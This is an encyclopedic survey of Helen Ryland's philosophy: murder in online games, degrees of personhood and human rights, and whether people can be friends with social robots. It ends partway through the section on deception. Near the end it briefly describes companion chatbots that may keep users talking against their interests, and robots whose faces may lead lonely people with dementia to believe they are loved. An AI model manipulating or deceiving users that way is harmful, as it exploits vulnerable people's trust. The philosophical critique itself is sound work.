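# Helen Ryland, philosopher of personhood, moral status and human–robot relations

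## Education, posts and publications

Helen Ryland is a philosopher based in the United Kingdom who writes about personhood, moral status and human–robot relations. She completed a doctorate at the University of Birmingham in 2020 and has taught as an Associate Lecturer at The Open University. Her published work consists of a thesis and four articles. The thesis and one article are about human beings whom theories of human rights tend to leave out. Two other articles are about robots, and the earliest article is about killing in online games.

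A being has moral status if someone can wrong it, not merely damage it. Humans and other animals have moral status, but a toaster does not. Ryland (2021) remarks in *Could you hate a robot?* that nobody can sensibly claim to have wronged a toaster by lying to it or neglecting it. She treats "morally considerable" and "moral standing" as equivalent to "moral status", though she acknowledges that some philosophers distinguish them.

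In *Whose rights are they anyway?*, Ryland (2022) describes human rights as belonging to everyone who qualifies as a holder and covering what people need, such as fair access to food, but not everything they might want, such as a bigger house. Ryland adds that states have strong duties to ensure that others respect these rights. Most philosophical accounts hold that being a person is enough for having human rights. In this sense, personhood is a status that a being has to earn by passing a test, usually of rationality or agency. An adult who can decide whether to marry and give reasons for the decision will pass, but someone with advanced dementia may not. Philosophers call such human beings marginal cases, and in *On the margins*, Ryland (2020) argues that most of them have some degree of personhood and some human rights.

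Robots raise a similar difficulty, since they too may have some of the properties that matter morally and lack others. John Danaher, a philosopher who has defended friendship with robots, interviewed Ryland for his podcast, Philosophical Disquisitions. In his notes to the episode, *Robot Friendship and Hatred*, he lists "subjects with dementia, nonhuman animals, and robots" as the marginal cases that her work examines. In a footnote to the article on hatred, Ryland writes that some robots have moral status or could soon have it, and that moral status can come in degrees. She refers the reader to her thesis for the full defence.

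### Degrees and posts

Ryland's first article, *Getting away with murder* (Ryland 2019), is an amended and expanded version of part of her MA dissertation. In it she thanks staff and students in Birmingham's philosophy department for many discussions of the material, but does not name the university that awarded the MA. She presented drafts at Birmingham's postgraduate seminar, the British Postgraduate Philosophy Association conference and the Oxford Graduate Philosophy conference, where Tom Douglas was the respondent. She also presented the paper at the Video Games and Virtual Ethics conference in 2017, at least three years before she finished her doctorate.

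Ryland submitted the doctoral thesis, *On the margins: personhood and moral status in marginal cases of human rights*, in June 2020 and defended it that September. Jussi Suikkanen, Heather Widdows and Jeremy Williams supervised it in Birmingham's Department of Philosophy. The Arts and Humanities Research Council, a British public research funder, paid for the work through a studentship from the Midlands3Cities Doctoral Training Partnership. The article on virtual murder carries the same grant number, so the award supported both works.

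The Open University post is harder to date. Ryland was there by March 2021, when the article on hatred listed her affiliations as Birmingham and The Open University. The article on friendship, published a few weeks later, listed only The Open University. Neither article gives her job title. She still held the post in 2022, when her author note described her as an Associate Lecturer there. Danaher uses the same title in introducing her.

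### Publications

Ryland's article on virtual murder appeared online in *Ethics and Information Technology* on 24 February 2019 and in print that June. Her thesis followed in 2020.

Ryland submitted her two articles on robots around the end of her doctorate. *AI & Society* received the article on hatred on 7 July 2020, about a month after she had submitted her thesis and before she had defended it. The journal accepted the article on 10 February 2021 and published it online on 15 March. In it she argues that humans could hate robots and that this hatred could wrong the robots. *Minds and Machines* received the other article on 30 September 2020, the month of her defence, and published it online on 3 April 2021. *It's Friendship, Jim, but Not as We Know It* (Ryland 2021) argues that people can already have some degree of friendship with robots built for social interaction. The submission dates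 show that her work on robots overlapped with her work on human rights.

In 2022 she returned to human rights with a critique of James Griffin, whose theory denies personhood to young children and people with dementia. The French journal *Implications philosophiques* published the article, which includes material from her thesis.

PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, lists Ryland's thesis and the three articles from 2019 and 2021, but nothing later. The list omits the Griffin article, so it is weak evidence that she has published nothing since.

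Danaher interviews Ryland about both of her robot articles in episode 94 of his podcast. Their topics include the limits of Aristotle's account of friendship, criticisms of friendship between humans and robots, and whether people already hate robots.

### Murder in online games

In the 2019 article, Ryland asks whether one player can really wrong another by killing that player's character. She uses the philosopher Morgan Luck's definition of virtual murder, under which a player commits it by directing a character to kill another in circumstances where the killing would be murder if the game world were real. Killing in self-defence, by accident or in a just war does not count. She considers only massively multiplayer online roleplaying games such as *World of Warcraft*, and only cases where a living person controls the victim. She sets aside cases such as running over a pedestrian in *Grand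 Theft Auto*, which is also virtual murder, because nobody is playing the pedestrian.

Ryland argues that what people do in a multiplayer game can affect real people, because players are dealing with each other, usually in real time, however fantastical the setting. Many people would object that it is only a game. The scholarly version of this objection goes back to Johan Huizinga's book *Homo Ludens* and the idea that play happens inside a "magic circle" with its own norms. A rugby player, for example, may throw an opponent to the ground, which would be assault in the street. Ryland does not rest her argument on hurt feelings, because a defender of the magic circle could say that a distressed victim has invested too much in the game or is a poor loser. She looks instead to Immanuel Kant's ethics for a wrong that would exist even if the victim shrugged it off.

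Kant's formula of humanity forbids treating any person merely as a means. Using people is often harmless, as when a shopper uses a salesperson to get food. It is wrong to use someone while disregarding that they are a rational agent with purposes of their own.

Two philosophers had already objected to certain virtual murders. Rami Ali objects to inappropriate engagement, where a player uses the game for private ends instead of the ends the game sets, for instance by modifying it to commit an atrocity that isn't part of the story. Matt McCormick objects to bad sportsmanship, where a player is so absorbed in winning or losing that he forgets the other player's goals. McCormick notes that this sounds much like treating someone as a mere means, but he still denies that the killing is wrong on Kantian grounds.

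One of his reasons is that bad sportsmanship occurs in every competitive game. If it made virtual killing wrong, it would also make dominoes and rugby wrong. That would condemn far too much, so good sportsmanship can only be a recommendation. His other reason concerns what Kantians call indirect duties. Kant thought people should avoid harming animals because cruelty may harden people and lead them to mistreat other humans. Violent games might harden players in the same way. But Kant did not condemn butchers or surgeons, who run the same risk, because society benefits from their work, and McCormick thinks players' enjoyment similarly outweighs the risk. Ryland mentions David Waddington's reply that society needs butchers and surgeons but not violent video games.

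Ryland's own reply does not depend on that rejoinder, because she does not think the duty is indirect. She objects to these killings because the killer is exploiting the other player, whatever the killer may later do to somebody else. By exploitation she means treating people in a way that they have no opportunity to consent to.

Ryland considers whether people who choose to log in to a violent game have consented to the violence, using Japa Pallikkathayil's account of tacit consent. On that account, people can change what others may do to them simply by acting in a certain way, whether or not they would agree if asked. For example, someone who leaves the house permits strangers to look at them. Ryland accepts the account but adds that joining a game amounts to consent only if the player is aware of how joining relates to the norms about killing in that game.

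She finds that awareness missing in three sorts of case. In the first, the rules or a shared understanding among the players forbid the killing. In *PlayerUnknown's Battlegrounds*, for example, a group may invite a stranger onto the team, finish a quest with the stranger's help and then murder the stranger. In the second, the norms are unclear. After a *World of Warcraft* player died in 2006, her guild, the group she played with, held a funeral for her character inside the game, and a rival guild massacred the mourners. In the third, experienced players deliberately hunt beginners who have not yet learned that other players can kill them. Ryland argues that the victims in all these cases had no chance to consent, so the killer used a person as a mere means. She does not condemn killings that the rules allow between players who know the rules.

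A critic might say that the victims agreed to more than Ryland admits, because they took on a social role. Punching a stranger to relieve stress is exploitation, but punching a boxer in the ring is not, since the boxer accepted the role and the blows that go with it. Perhaps everyone who enters a combative game likewise accepts the role of opponent. Ryland answers that people can take on such a role only if they understand their relation to whoever is using them and have the information they need to decide whether to continue. A recruit whose teammates are waiting to kill them may know that they are an opponent in the game, but cannot be expected to know that they are these players' next victim.

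How far this succeeds depends on how much a player has to know, and Ryland is not consistent about that. In the main text she requires a "full and definitive understanding" of how and when virtual murder is permissible. A footnote about beginners suggests a weaker test, that a player need only know virtual murder could happen in the game. The mourners probably did consent by the weaker test, since they knew *World of Warcraft* was a combative game. Hardly anyone meets the stricter test for anything in a game governed by unwritten customs. The hunted beginners are her strongest case, because they meet neither test.

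Her answer to McCormick about other sports also has a gap. She says that boxers tacitly consent to their opponents' actions while the victims in her cases do not, and she takes this to separate online games from competitive sport. Yet a rugby player does not consent to a deliberate foul either. It would seem simpler for her to accept the comparison and say that the foul is wrong but rugby itself is fine. That would meet McCormick's worry about condemning whole games. It would also require little change to her position, since she already allows that the argument could extend to any multiplayer game and to other exploitative acts, such as freezing another player's movements just to spoil their plans.

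Ryland's 2019 article is unusual in focusing on the victim to explain why a virtual act is wrong. Ulbricht (2023), in *A Kantian response to the Gamer's Dilemma*, discusses a puzzle that has occupied much of the literature on game ethics: people tend to think virtual murder is permissible and virtual child molestation is not, yet it is hard to find a relevant moral difference between them. Ulbricht reports that most responses are expressivist, meaning that they judge a virtual act by the immorality it expresses. Ryland could take the victim's moral status for granted in 2019 because a human player controlled every murdered character in her examples, whereas her thesis and her article on hatred deal with beings whose moral status is disputed.

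## Personhood as a matter of degree

In her thesis, Ryland rejects both parts of a view of personhood that she finds in most philosophical accounts of human rights. The view is unitary, because it makes a single property the test of being a person, and binary, because it holds that a being either is a person or is not.

A binary test for personhood can rest on a property that comes in degrees. *Misadventures of Sentience*, an article on animals and equality, uses money to show how such properties differ from all-or-nothing ones. We can ask both whether someone has any money and how much they have, but nothing can be more or less of a number. People also have more or less rationality, and a defender of the binary view picks some level of it and counts everyone who reaches that level as a person.

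Young children and many people with dementia do not reach that level, which raises the problem of marginal cases. The claim that all persons have human rights does not strictly exclude them, since they might have human rights for some other reason. But a theory with no other basis for human rights implies that they have none, and leaves it unclear how others should treat them.

Ryland argues that nobody can solve the problem while holding a unitary, binary view of personhood. She claims that many properties are conducive to personhood and that all of them come in degrees. On her view, which human rights someone has depends on which of these properties they have and on the threats they face. She concludes that most marginal cases have human rights, which leaves open the possibility that a few have none.

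In her later article, Ryland cites a 2018 Human Rights Watch report on American nursing homes that overmedicate people with dementia. A resident of such a home faces a threat that a healthy forty-year-old does not, and so might have a right against needless sedation even if we haven't settled whether the resident is a full person. It is less clear that the forty-year-old lacks this right, since they may have it too but never need it.

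One philosophical objection applies to any list of properties, including Ryland's longer one. According to *On the very idea of criteria for personhood*, philosophers mistake parts of an ideal of personhood, such as self-consciousness and emotionality, for tests that a creature must pass to be a person at all. People normally recognise someone as a person before they look for such properties. A nurse, for example, does not check a patient for self-consciousness before treating him as a person. If this is right, Ryland's test is an improvement but still rests on the same mistake. She could answer that she is concerned with unusual cases, in which a court or a hospital may need some basis for deciding what a particular patient has a right to.

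### Griffin on who has human rights

Ryland's 2022 article is about an influential binary view that James Griffin set out in *On Human Rights* (2008). Griffin's test of personhood is normative agency, the capacity to choose and pursue one's own conception of a worthwhile life. It has three conditions, which he calls autonomy, liberty and minimum provision. Ryland explains them with the example of Sally, who wants to marry. Sally has to make the choice herself, others have to leave her free to act on it, and she needs the means to carry it out, such as a marriage licence and an officiant. Autonomy is the demanding condition, because Sally must be able to reflect on her options.

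Griffin accepts that this rules out foetuses, infants, children, people with severe psychological impairments and people with dementia. Since he thinks only normative agents have human rights, none of them has any, at least to begin with. Nonhuman animals fail the test too. Ryland notes that their exclusion may also be a problem, but sets the issue aside for lack of space.

Griffin does not think this outcome should alarm anyone. He blames the alarm on a "destructive modern tendency" to turn every important moral matter into a matter of rights. He has a point, because someone can do a serious wrong without violating a human right, and if every serious wrong counted as a human rights violation, the term would no longer identify a distinct kind of wrong. A being can also have moral status without having human rights, so Griffin can deny that an infant has human rights and still hold that cruelty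 wrongs the infant.

He needs to explain how well these other reasons protect people. He makes two suggestions, and Ryland argues that both fail.

### Gaining agency and losing it

Griffin first suggests making an exception for children. He thinks children acquire rights in stages as they acquire agency. A child has fewer human rights than an adult, but the rights a child has are just as strong.

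Ryland takes Griffin to mean that children are special because they will become normative agents, and she tests the idea on three hypothetical people. Chris is an ordinary adult. Anne is not yet a normative agent but will become one. Brad was once a normative agent but has advanced dementia and will not be one again. Ryland stipulates that Anne and Brad are otherwise alike, with the same cognitive abilities, the same degree of sentience and the same ways of interacting with others. On Griffin's view, Anne has some human rights and Brad has none. The only remaining difference that could justify this is that Anne is gaining agency while Brad is losing it. Ryland sees nothing morally significant in that difference, and she compares favouring Anne because of it to favouring people because they are male or white.

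Griffin could say that something else sets Anne apart, such as sentience or membership of a group. Ryland replies that human rights would then have two separate grounds, because Anne's rights would rest on this other property and not on normative agency.

Other philosophers have doubted that potential matters so much. Joel Feinberg observed that a potential president of the United States has no claim to command the military. Clarke and Savulescu (2021) point out in *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* that it is hard to say where potential stops, since an unfertilised egg and a sperm together have the potential to become an adult. Opponents of abortion have tried to distinguish kinds of potential in reply, but Clarke and Savulescu are not persuaded that the distinctions work.

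Still, potential seems to matter somewhat. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* notes, people give scholarships to children who might become great musicians, and adults would arguably wrong children by failing to prepare them to vote one day. Anne plausibly has a claim to schooling that Brad lacks, and she has a long future that neglect could ruin. Ryland's comparison with racism is therefore too hasty, because being at the start of a life affects what a person needs and being white does not.

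That is not enough to defend Griffin's view, because the same entry warns against inferring a being's moral status from the strength of the reasons for helping it. For example, death may be far worse for a human than for a rabbit, which would be a stronger reason to save the human even if the two had the same status. Likewise, Anne's future can give her a claim to an education without giving her a moral status that Brad lacks. Hunger and beatings are bad for both of them now, whether their agency is growing or declining. Ryland's scalar account can accommodate the difference in their claims to schooling, since it allows people with different properties to have different rights.

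Ryland needs only to compare Anne with Brad. If it counts in Anne's favour that she will be like Chris, someone has to explain why it doesn't count at all in Brad's favour that he used to be like Chris. She does not have to show that Brad keeps his rights because of what he used to be. Some philosophers might say that he does, but according to the encyclopedia, it is unclear how anyone could defend the claim.

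Her reading of Griffin is less secure. In the passage she quotes, he credits children with "some degree of agency" already. If present agency is what counts, he can distinguish a seven-year-old from a man with advanced dementia without mentioning the future. But then he also has to give some human rights to someone in the early stages of dementia, who may have at least as much agency as the seven-year-old. Ryland should welcome this, because it amounts to giving up the binary threshold. Newborns and people in the last stages of dementia have little or no agency of this kind, so for them Griffin has to rely on his second suggestion.

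### Rights that are "just as good"

Griffin's second suggestion covers everyone the test excludes. He proposes that they may have general moral rights simply because they are human, and that these would be "just as good" as human rights for all practical purposes. He does not say what that would take, so Ryland works it out. These rights would need a ground other than normative agency, perhaps sentience or the capacity to have interests, and they would have to impose duties as strong as those that human rights impose.

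Ryland introduces Debra, an ordinary adult, and asks what makes human rights good enough for her. She finds three features that theorists broadly agree on. Human rights are weakly universal, meaning that every person has them whatever their race, gender or merit. They are minimum standards, so they cover only what people need. They also have high priority, so they usually outweigh competing moral considerations, and if a state fails in its duty to secure them, other states have a strong but not absolute duty to intervene. Emma, an excluded human, has Griffin's other rights instead of human rights.

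If Emma's rights have all three features, she is well protected, but Ryland argues that one of the two sets of rights is then redundant. Debra is also sentient and has interests, so she already has every right Emma has, and human rights add nothing. Alternatively, Emma's rights are human rights, because these features distinguish human rights from other rights. Griffin cannot accept either result, because he wrote his book to explain why ordinary adults have human rights, and he denies that Emma has any.

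If Emma's rights lack one of the features, Ryland argues, they are no longer just as good:

- **Universality.** Another excluded human, Frida, could be exactly like Emma and have the other rights while Emma has none.
- **Minimum standards.** Emma might be entitled to less than she needs, which would expose her to mistreatment. If she were entitled to more, Debra would be worse off than Emma, which Griffin would not want either.
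- **High priority.** Suppose a surgeon has promised to meet a friend at the time of an operation. If Debra is the patient, the surgeon must break the promise, but if Emma is the patient, the promise might win. A state could also neglect Emma whenever it had a better use for the money.

In the first version of the redundancy argument, Ryland assumes that the two sets of rights protect the same things. Griffin could reply that Debra's human rights include freedoms that are of no use to Emma, such as the freedom to choose a career. Ryland anticipates this in a footnote and answers that rights with the same three features would still be human rights even if they protected different things. The argument's weakness is that it depends on those features being enough to make something a human right. Griffin has reason to deny that they are, because for him human rights are the rights that people have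 as normative agents. On that definition, Emma's rights could have the same three features as Debra's and still be rights of another kind, much as an employee and a lodger might have equally strong claims against the same person under different contracts.

This answer would create a problem for Griffin. If Emma's protection is the same in every respect, it is hard to see why it matters whether we call it a human right. His best reason for refusing to do so is his complaint about the spread of rights, but he weakens that complaint by giving Emma a second set of rights. The complaint would fit better with the view that people have strong duties to Emma but she has no rights at all.

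The case of the surgeon is also less decisive than Ryland suggests. She considers only high-priority and low-priority rights, but priority is surely a matter of degree. Emma's right to an operation could easily outweigh a promise to meet a friend and still be a little weaker than Debra's. That would refute Griffin's claim that the other rights are just as good, since Debra would take priority when their cases were otherwise close. But it would not show that Emma lacks the protection she deserves unless she deserves exactly what Debra does, which Griffin would dispute.

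Ryland adds that many people want states to protect these groups strongly. Besides the report on nursing homes, she cites two others from Human Rights Watch, on abuse in Senegalese schools and on prisoners with disabilities in Australia. The reports are good evidence that such mistreatment is an international concern, but weaker evidence about the moral basis of that concern, because Griffin could see them as examples of the tendency he criticizes.

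### Equal standing

Ryland uses degrees of personhood to include people like Brad and Emma as persons. But ordinary adults also differ in rationality and in most other properties that might make someone a person, and it is not obvious why those differences shouldn't matter too. If moral status were based on intelligence, a scalar view would give cleverer people a stronger right not to be killed, and hardly anyone believes that. Sentience raises the same difficulty. *Artificial Persons* (2026) describes someone with partial anhedonia, whose experiences feel much less pleasant or unpleasant than other people's. If moral status rose with sentience, this person would seem to have a lower status. Clarke and Savulescu are convinced that ordinary adults are equals, and they note that defenders of slavery appealed to supposed natural differences between people.

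Ryland has a partial answer because her second claim is about which rights people have, not how strong those rights are. Someone with less personhood could have fewer rights, each as strong as anyone else's. Griffin holds this view about children. Killing a dull person would then be no more permissible than killing a clever one, provided that both have the right to life. But someone with fewer rights is still less protected, and adults with different properties could have different rights.

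She could also let personhood rise by degrees and then level off. David DeGrazia has described such a view favourably, and Jeff McMahan has considered a similar one. This kind of view relies on what John Rawls called a range property. Floris (2023) defines this in *Contingency, arbitrariness and the basis of moral equality* as the binary property of having some scalar properties within a certain range. Everyone within the range is equal, however much their scalar properties differ.

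This brings back a threshold and the question of why it belongs at one point and not slightly lower. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* (2025) sets out this problem in detail. Many philosophers reply that the threshold is merely vague, just as nobody can say exactly what the voting age should be, although three is too low and thirty is too high. But a vague zone has edges too, and two almost identical people can fall on opposite sides of an edge. Vagueness is also harder to accept when so much depends on the result.

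Some defenders of equality deny that a scale of capacities threatens it. *The problem of equal moral status* argues that the puzzle arises only on a particular assumption about how people should respond to variations in a valuable property. Nethanel Lipshitz defends grounding equality in an all-or-nothing property that every human has. Ryland could more easily adopt the first idea, since she has rejected all-or-nothing personhood. She would then say that Brad deserves respect for having some of the relevant properties, and that Chris does not always deserve more respect for having more of them.

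Animals make this harder. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* concludes that crossing a threshold can make only a moderate difference to moral status, and that large differences must come from how far apart two beings are on the scale. If so, nobody has a principled way to hold both that all persons are equal and that persons rank above other animals. Ryland's scale already extends down to people with very limited agency. If some animals have as many of the relevant properties as Brad, and to the same degree, she needs a further reason to deny them comparable rights.

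## Friendship with robots

In the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, about half the world's population was under strict distancing orders, and many care homes turned away even residents' families. In *You've got a friend in me* (2020), the bioethicist Nancy Jecker proposed that engineers design robots as companions and friends for lonely older people, both in pandemics and in ageing societies generally. Ryland supports this proposal in her 2021 article in *Minds and Machines*, but thinks Jecker needs an answer to philosophers who deny that a robot can be anyone's friend.

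Robots can benefit people without being their friends. According to *Exploring intergenerational interactions with tiny social robots*, research in several countries has found that PARO, a robot shaped like a baby seal, reduces stress, anxiety and the use of antipsychotic drugs among older people with dementia. Ryland defends the stronger claim that people can already be friends with some social robots, such as Pepper and Buddy, which can supposedly recognise human emotions and respond to them. Most social robots look like a human or an animal, and they can hold a simple conversation, smile and make eye contact.

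### The case against robot friends

Most philosophers who discuss friendship start from Aristotle. Ryland draws nine conditions from their work, and most of these writers treat some combination of them as necessary for friendship:

- Reciprocity: both parties acknowledge the friendship and bear each other good will.
- Empathy: they can empathise with each other, which seems to require similar needs and vulnerabilities.
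- Self-knowledge: they help each other to learn about themselves and become better people.
- Shared life: they do things together in several areas of life, partly for the sake of each other's company.
- Associative duties: they owe each other more than they owe strangers, such as seeing the best in each other.
- Affection and well-wishing: they care for each other, which can range from basic good will to working for the other's benefit.
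- Love and admiration based on virtue: they love each other for qualities such as kindness and courage.
- Honesty: they largely know the truth about each other.
- Equality: they are basically social equals, and neither has power over the other.

Critics use these conditions to make two arguments. First, they argue that robots cannot be our friends because robots cannot meet the conditions. For instance, a robot does not love anyone back. Second, they argue that friendships with robots are wrong even if people want them, because either the robot deceives the human into thinking that it meets the conditions or the human deceives themselves. People might also come to prefer "perfect" robots to imperfect humans, and then exclude or mistreat those humans. Ryland concedes that both arguments seem to succeed if the conditions are strictly necessary.

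### Two defences that Ryland rejects

One could defend robot friends by dropping some of the conditions for friendship. The philosophers Cocking and Kennett argue that real friends seldom serve as moral examples to each other, which counts against requiring self-knowledge or admiration for virtue. Ryland suggests that equality could be dropped too, and mentions the film *The Breakfast Club*, in which five teenagers of very different social standing become friends in detention. But a robot would still have to meet the remaining conditions, including empathy. She also points out that an old-fashioned condition may need updating instead of removing. Perhaps friends should help us see who we are, even if they needn't improve us.

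In *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (2019), John Danaher argues that robots can plausibly be virtue friends. Aristotle considered virtue friendship the highest kind, above friendships of utility and pleasure. For Danaher, it requires mutuality, authenticity, equality and diversity (sharing many areas of life). Human friends are never perfectly equal and never share everything, so he asks only for imperfect equality and diversity. He thinks robots could meet these two conditions, since they are already better than us at some things and worse at others, and a drone could go almost anywhere with its owner.

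Ryland replies that going along is too passive, because we want friends to take part in an event and enjoy it with us. An iPhone also outdoes us in some respects, falls short in others and goes wherever we go, yet it seems wrong to call it a friend. She has a similar worry about mutuality and authenticity, which Danaher thinks people show through consistent performances. The voice assistant Alexa will talk to her about dinosaurs for as long as she likes without sounding bored, but this doesn't show that Alexa is interested in dinosaurs. Danaher could require more varied performances, including unprompted ones. But few if any robots of the time would have met this requirement, so he would have been defending future friendships when Jecker's isolated people already needed friends.

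Her objection about equality is weaker. Danaher considers differences in ability, and Ryland says that robots also differ from us in moral, legal and social status. She compares Ann, whom others treat as a full person, with Catherine, whom they grant a lower status, perhaps because she has dementia. Ryland says that the two are plainly unequal, not imperfectly equal. Ann and Catherine could surely be friends even if that is true. In *Can we be friends with AI?*, Munn and Weijers (2023) similarly regard friendships between people with and without cognitive disabilities as real and valuable despite great inequality. Ryland's example is a better reason to drop the requirement of equality than to doubt that robots meet it, and her own view does drop it.

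### Degrees of friendship

On the degrees-of-friendship view, mutual good will is the only necessary condition for friendship. Ryland argues that someone who wants to harm you has made you a victim, and nobody can be a person's friend and victim at once. She also thinks empathy and shared activities amount to friendship only when they come from good will. All the other conditions are optional, and a friendship is stronger the more of them it meets. Unlike her account of personhood, this view combines a scale with a threshold.

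Ryland illustrates it with three friendships she might have with other humans. The table shows how many things each contains besides mutual good will. It also includes a social robot of the kind available when she wrote.

| Friend | Optional components | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Bill, a work friend | shared activities | 1 |
| May, a virtual pen pal | perceived equality, empathy | 2 |
| Sam, an old friend | acknowledged friendship, empathy, shared activities, associative duties | 4 |
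| A social robot in 2021 | some shared activities | 1 |

She concludes that all three friendships are genuine, but hers with Sam is the strongest and hers with Bill the weakest. She thinks that we can already have a weak friendship with most robots because they can share some activities with us. More advanced robots might also give and receive empathy, though she admits that robot emotion is controversial. In her view, nobody can yet be best friends with a robot, but a weak friendship can still bring benefits, as hers with Bill does.

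### Whether a robot can have good will

The robot qualifies as a friend only if it has good will, and Ryland argues that it does in a single footnote. She calls the opposing view "largely baseless" and blames it on dystopian fiction about murderous robots. She says social robots are meant to be teachers, companions and priests, so their makers program them not to harm people.

Designing robots not to harm us shows at most that they bear us no ill will. A lawnmower may have a guard that stops it from cutting its owner, but the guard is not evidence of good will. Lott and Hasselberger (2025) criticise Ryland's footnote on these grounds in *With Friends Like These*. They say that good will in a friendship involves caring about the other person for that person's sake, and that a design that prevents harm is no evidence of such care.

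Klingsheim (2025), in *Against the Possibility of AI-Human Friendship*, argues that friendly behaviour is evidence of friendship, not the friendship itself. In one of Klingsheim's examples, Ala does everything a friend would do for Pia, but only because her popularity protects his own status. We can judge human friends by their behaviour because it usually comes from friendly attitudes, but we have no such reason to trust it in a machine that can produce the behaviour without the attitude.

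Dan Weijers and Nick Munn, of the University of Waikato, offer a better defence than Ryland's. In *Human-AI friendship* (2022), they hold that friendship needs only mutual positive intentions and mostly rewarding interactions. They define a positive intention as a desire for good things to happen to someone and a belief that bringing them about is worthwhile. No feeling has to accompany it. They mention people with depersonalisation disorder, who may know that they love their families without being able to feel it. A theory that required feelings would imply that these people cannot be friends to anyone.

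If friendship doesn't require feelings, an AI system with a person's good among its goals might qualify as a friend. Critics object that such a system is like someone under orders to be your friend. Weijers and Munn reply that genes and upbringing also determine whom humans care about, and we don't think less of human friendships for that.

That is a fair answer about where good will comes from, but it does not show that any particular machine has it. Munn and Weijers are too confident when they say that we could be sure that programmed AI has only positive intentions towards its designated friends. As Klingsheim points out, companies profit when people use their systems as much as possible, so a companion might aim to keep its user talking even when the user would be better off going out. Engineers also train conversational systems on huge amounts of text and then adjust them with human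 feedback, rather than simply writing in a wish for the user's good. Ryland could adopt the Waikato definition, but she would then need evidence of what a given robot aims at, not just evidence that it is harmless.

The human must also have good will towards the robot, and Lott and Hasselberger think this is the greater difficulty. They compare a car with a camel. Things can be good or bad for both, but what is good for a car depends on what people want cars for. A camel eats, drinks and breathes to keep itself alive, and its health matters to it whether or not anybody wants to ride it. We can care about the camel for its own sake, but we care about a car only because of some interest people take in it. Lott and Hasselberger argue that chatbots are like cars in this respect, so nobody who understands what a chatbot is can sensibly be a friend to one.

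Weijers and Munn think that people already value rivers, ecosystems and lovingly restored cars for their own sake, and they describe users who check on how their chatbots are feeling. Those users may be wishing well to a character rather than to the software. Lott and Hasselberger imagine Lamentbot, a program that plays a person in despair so that therapists can practise on it. The character is miserable when the program works perfectly, so it is unclear whether a friend of Lamentbot should want the program or the character to do well.

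Ryland can meet this objection only if some robots have interests of their own. She believes that some robots have moral status or could soon have it, but the friendship article offers little support for this beyond a footnote citing work on robot emotion and pain. Lott and Hasselberger are discussing existing systems, so their argument does not rule out a future machine with a good of its own. But it is a serious problem for the view that people can be friends with robots now.

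Mutual good will may also not be enough for friendship. Ryland says she is not friends with her students unless there is mutual good will, even if she empathises with them and teaches them. But most teachers wish their students well, and many students return the feeling. By her count, such a student would be a closer friend than Bill. Prvulovich (2025), in *Can AI friends escape the charge of parasociality or inauthenticity?*, raises the case of a caring nurse or teacher as an objection to Weijers and Munn, and suggests that we value friends partly because they have singled us out. A robot has not singled out its owner if it would be just as kind to the next one.

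### The iPhone again

Ryland's objection to Danaher applies to her own view. An iPhone does not want to hurt anyone, so it meets the threshold as she applies it to robots. Her long talks with Alexa look like a shared activity. The phone would then be a friend to the same degree as the robot and Bill.

She could answer that she is discussing only social robots. That limits the scope of the article, but the theory gives no reason to exclude a phone with the same components. She could also insist on real good will, which would exclude the phone and probably Pepper. Her remaining option is to accept the phone as a very weak friend and give up the intuition she used against Danaher.

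The idea that a program on a phone could be a friend is less strange than it was in 2021. According to Lott and Hasselberger, the companion chatbot app Replika has an estimated 25 million users, and many people describe their Replika as a friend. These users may be mistaken, but it is no longer obvious that a friend needs a face and a body.

### Counting components

Ryland measures the strength of a friendship by counting its components, so the result depends on how she divides them. Her entry for Bill mentions work, corporate bonding and after-work drinks. Counted separately, these would give Bill three components and rank him above May. She notes that some of the nine conditions overlap, such as reciprocity and affection, but keeps them apart because other writers do. Counting also gives perceived equality the same weight as empathy, and a single lunch the same weight as twenty years of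 lunches.

Today's machines make the difficulty more pressing. According to *Perceived human-robot relational structures*, a 2026 article, advances such as GPT models are bringing communication robots into society, and people are expected to perceive these robots as social partners. Lott and Hasselberger describe what conversational systems can do: discuss complex topics, ask questions, tell jokes, refer to past events and respond to a user's emotions. A robot running such a system can plausibly supply more of Ryland's components than Pepper could:

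- It can share activities, at least those that consist of talking, across a far wider range of subjects.
- It can acknowledge the friendship in words.
- It may help with self-knowledge, since Replika users say that they value its encouragement to reflect on themselves.
- Some users may perceive it as an equal. Munn and Weijers cite a survey of 131 members of a Replika forum, who scored an average of 4.22 out of 5 on a scale of how far they saw human qualities in the chatbot. Members of a fan forum are hardly typical users, however, and seeing something as human-like is not quite seeing it as an equal.

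Empathy is more doubtful, because these systems classify signs of emotion and respond fittingly, but no one has shown that they feel anything. Associative duties and love based on virtue are doubtful too. But the robot already has four components, as many as Sam. If it also had good will, it would be, by Ryland's count, as strong a friend as her old friend, a conclusion few people would accept.

Ryland's account could support a better measure of friendship. She says in a footnote that humans and robots can meet the same conditions in different ways and to different degrees, so a robot's acknowledgement of a friendship could count for less than Sam's. But she does not say how to weigh one component against another. Weijers and Munn do offer a way to measure a friendship's strength. They consider it stronger when the good intentions are stronger and when the rewarding interactions are more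 numerous or more rewarding. By this measure, a friendship with Sam would be much stronger than one with a recently bought robot, but perhaps not stronger than one with a chatbot that someone has talked to every day for years.

### Genuine friends or quasi-friends

Ruby Hornsby concluded in a doctoral thesis at the University of Leeds that existing social robots cannot be friends with humans. Hornsby (2025), in *Can humans be friends with social robots?*, argues that friendship requires mutual love and recognition, and that neither exists between humans and robots. Some human–robot relationships are "quasi-friendships", which look like friendships but are not. People can imagine that the conditions are met, and robots can display or imitate what friends often do, such as giving gifts, spending time together and offering words of affirmation.

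Ryland anticipates the suggestion that a robot is only a quasi-friend. She answers that this assumes the Aristotelian conditions are correct, which is the question in dispute, and that her own conditions apply to humans and robots alike. If a robot meets them, it is a friend in the same sense that Bill is. This is a good reply to someone who holds robots to a special standard, but Hornsby requires all friends to love each other. A problem with this stricter standard is that Bill may not love Ryland either, and it seems harsh to call a friendly colleague a quasi-friend.

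Even so, Hornsby's label fits the robots of 2021 better, because by Ryland's own threshold even a weak friendship requires mutual good will. Unless Pepper has good will, the conversations and smiles only resemble what friends do.

### Deception and displacement

Ryland gives three replies to the argument that robot friendships are wrong. To the charge of deception, she replies that people can accept a robot as a friend without believing that it empathises with them or loves them, because empathy and love are optional parts of friendship. This works for someone who knows what the robot lacks. But its makers give it a face and a smile to encourage a warm response, and a lonely person with dementia may well believe that it loves them. That person is still deceived, even if friendship doesn't require love.

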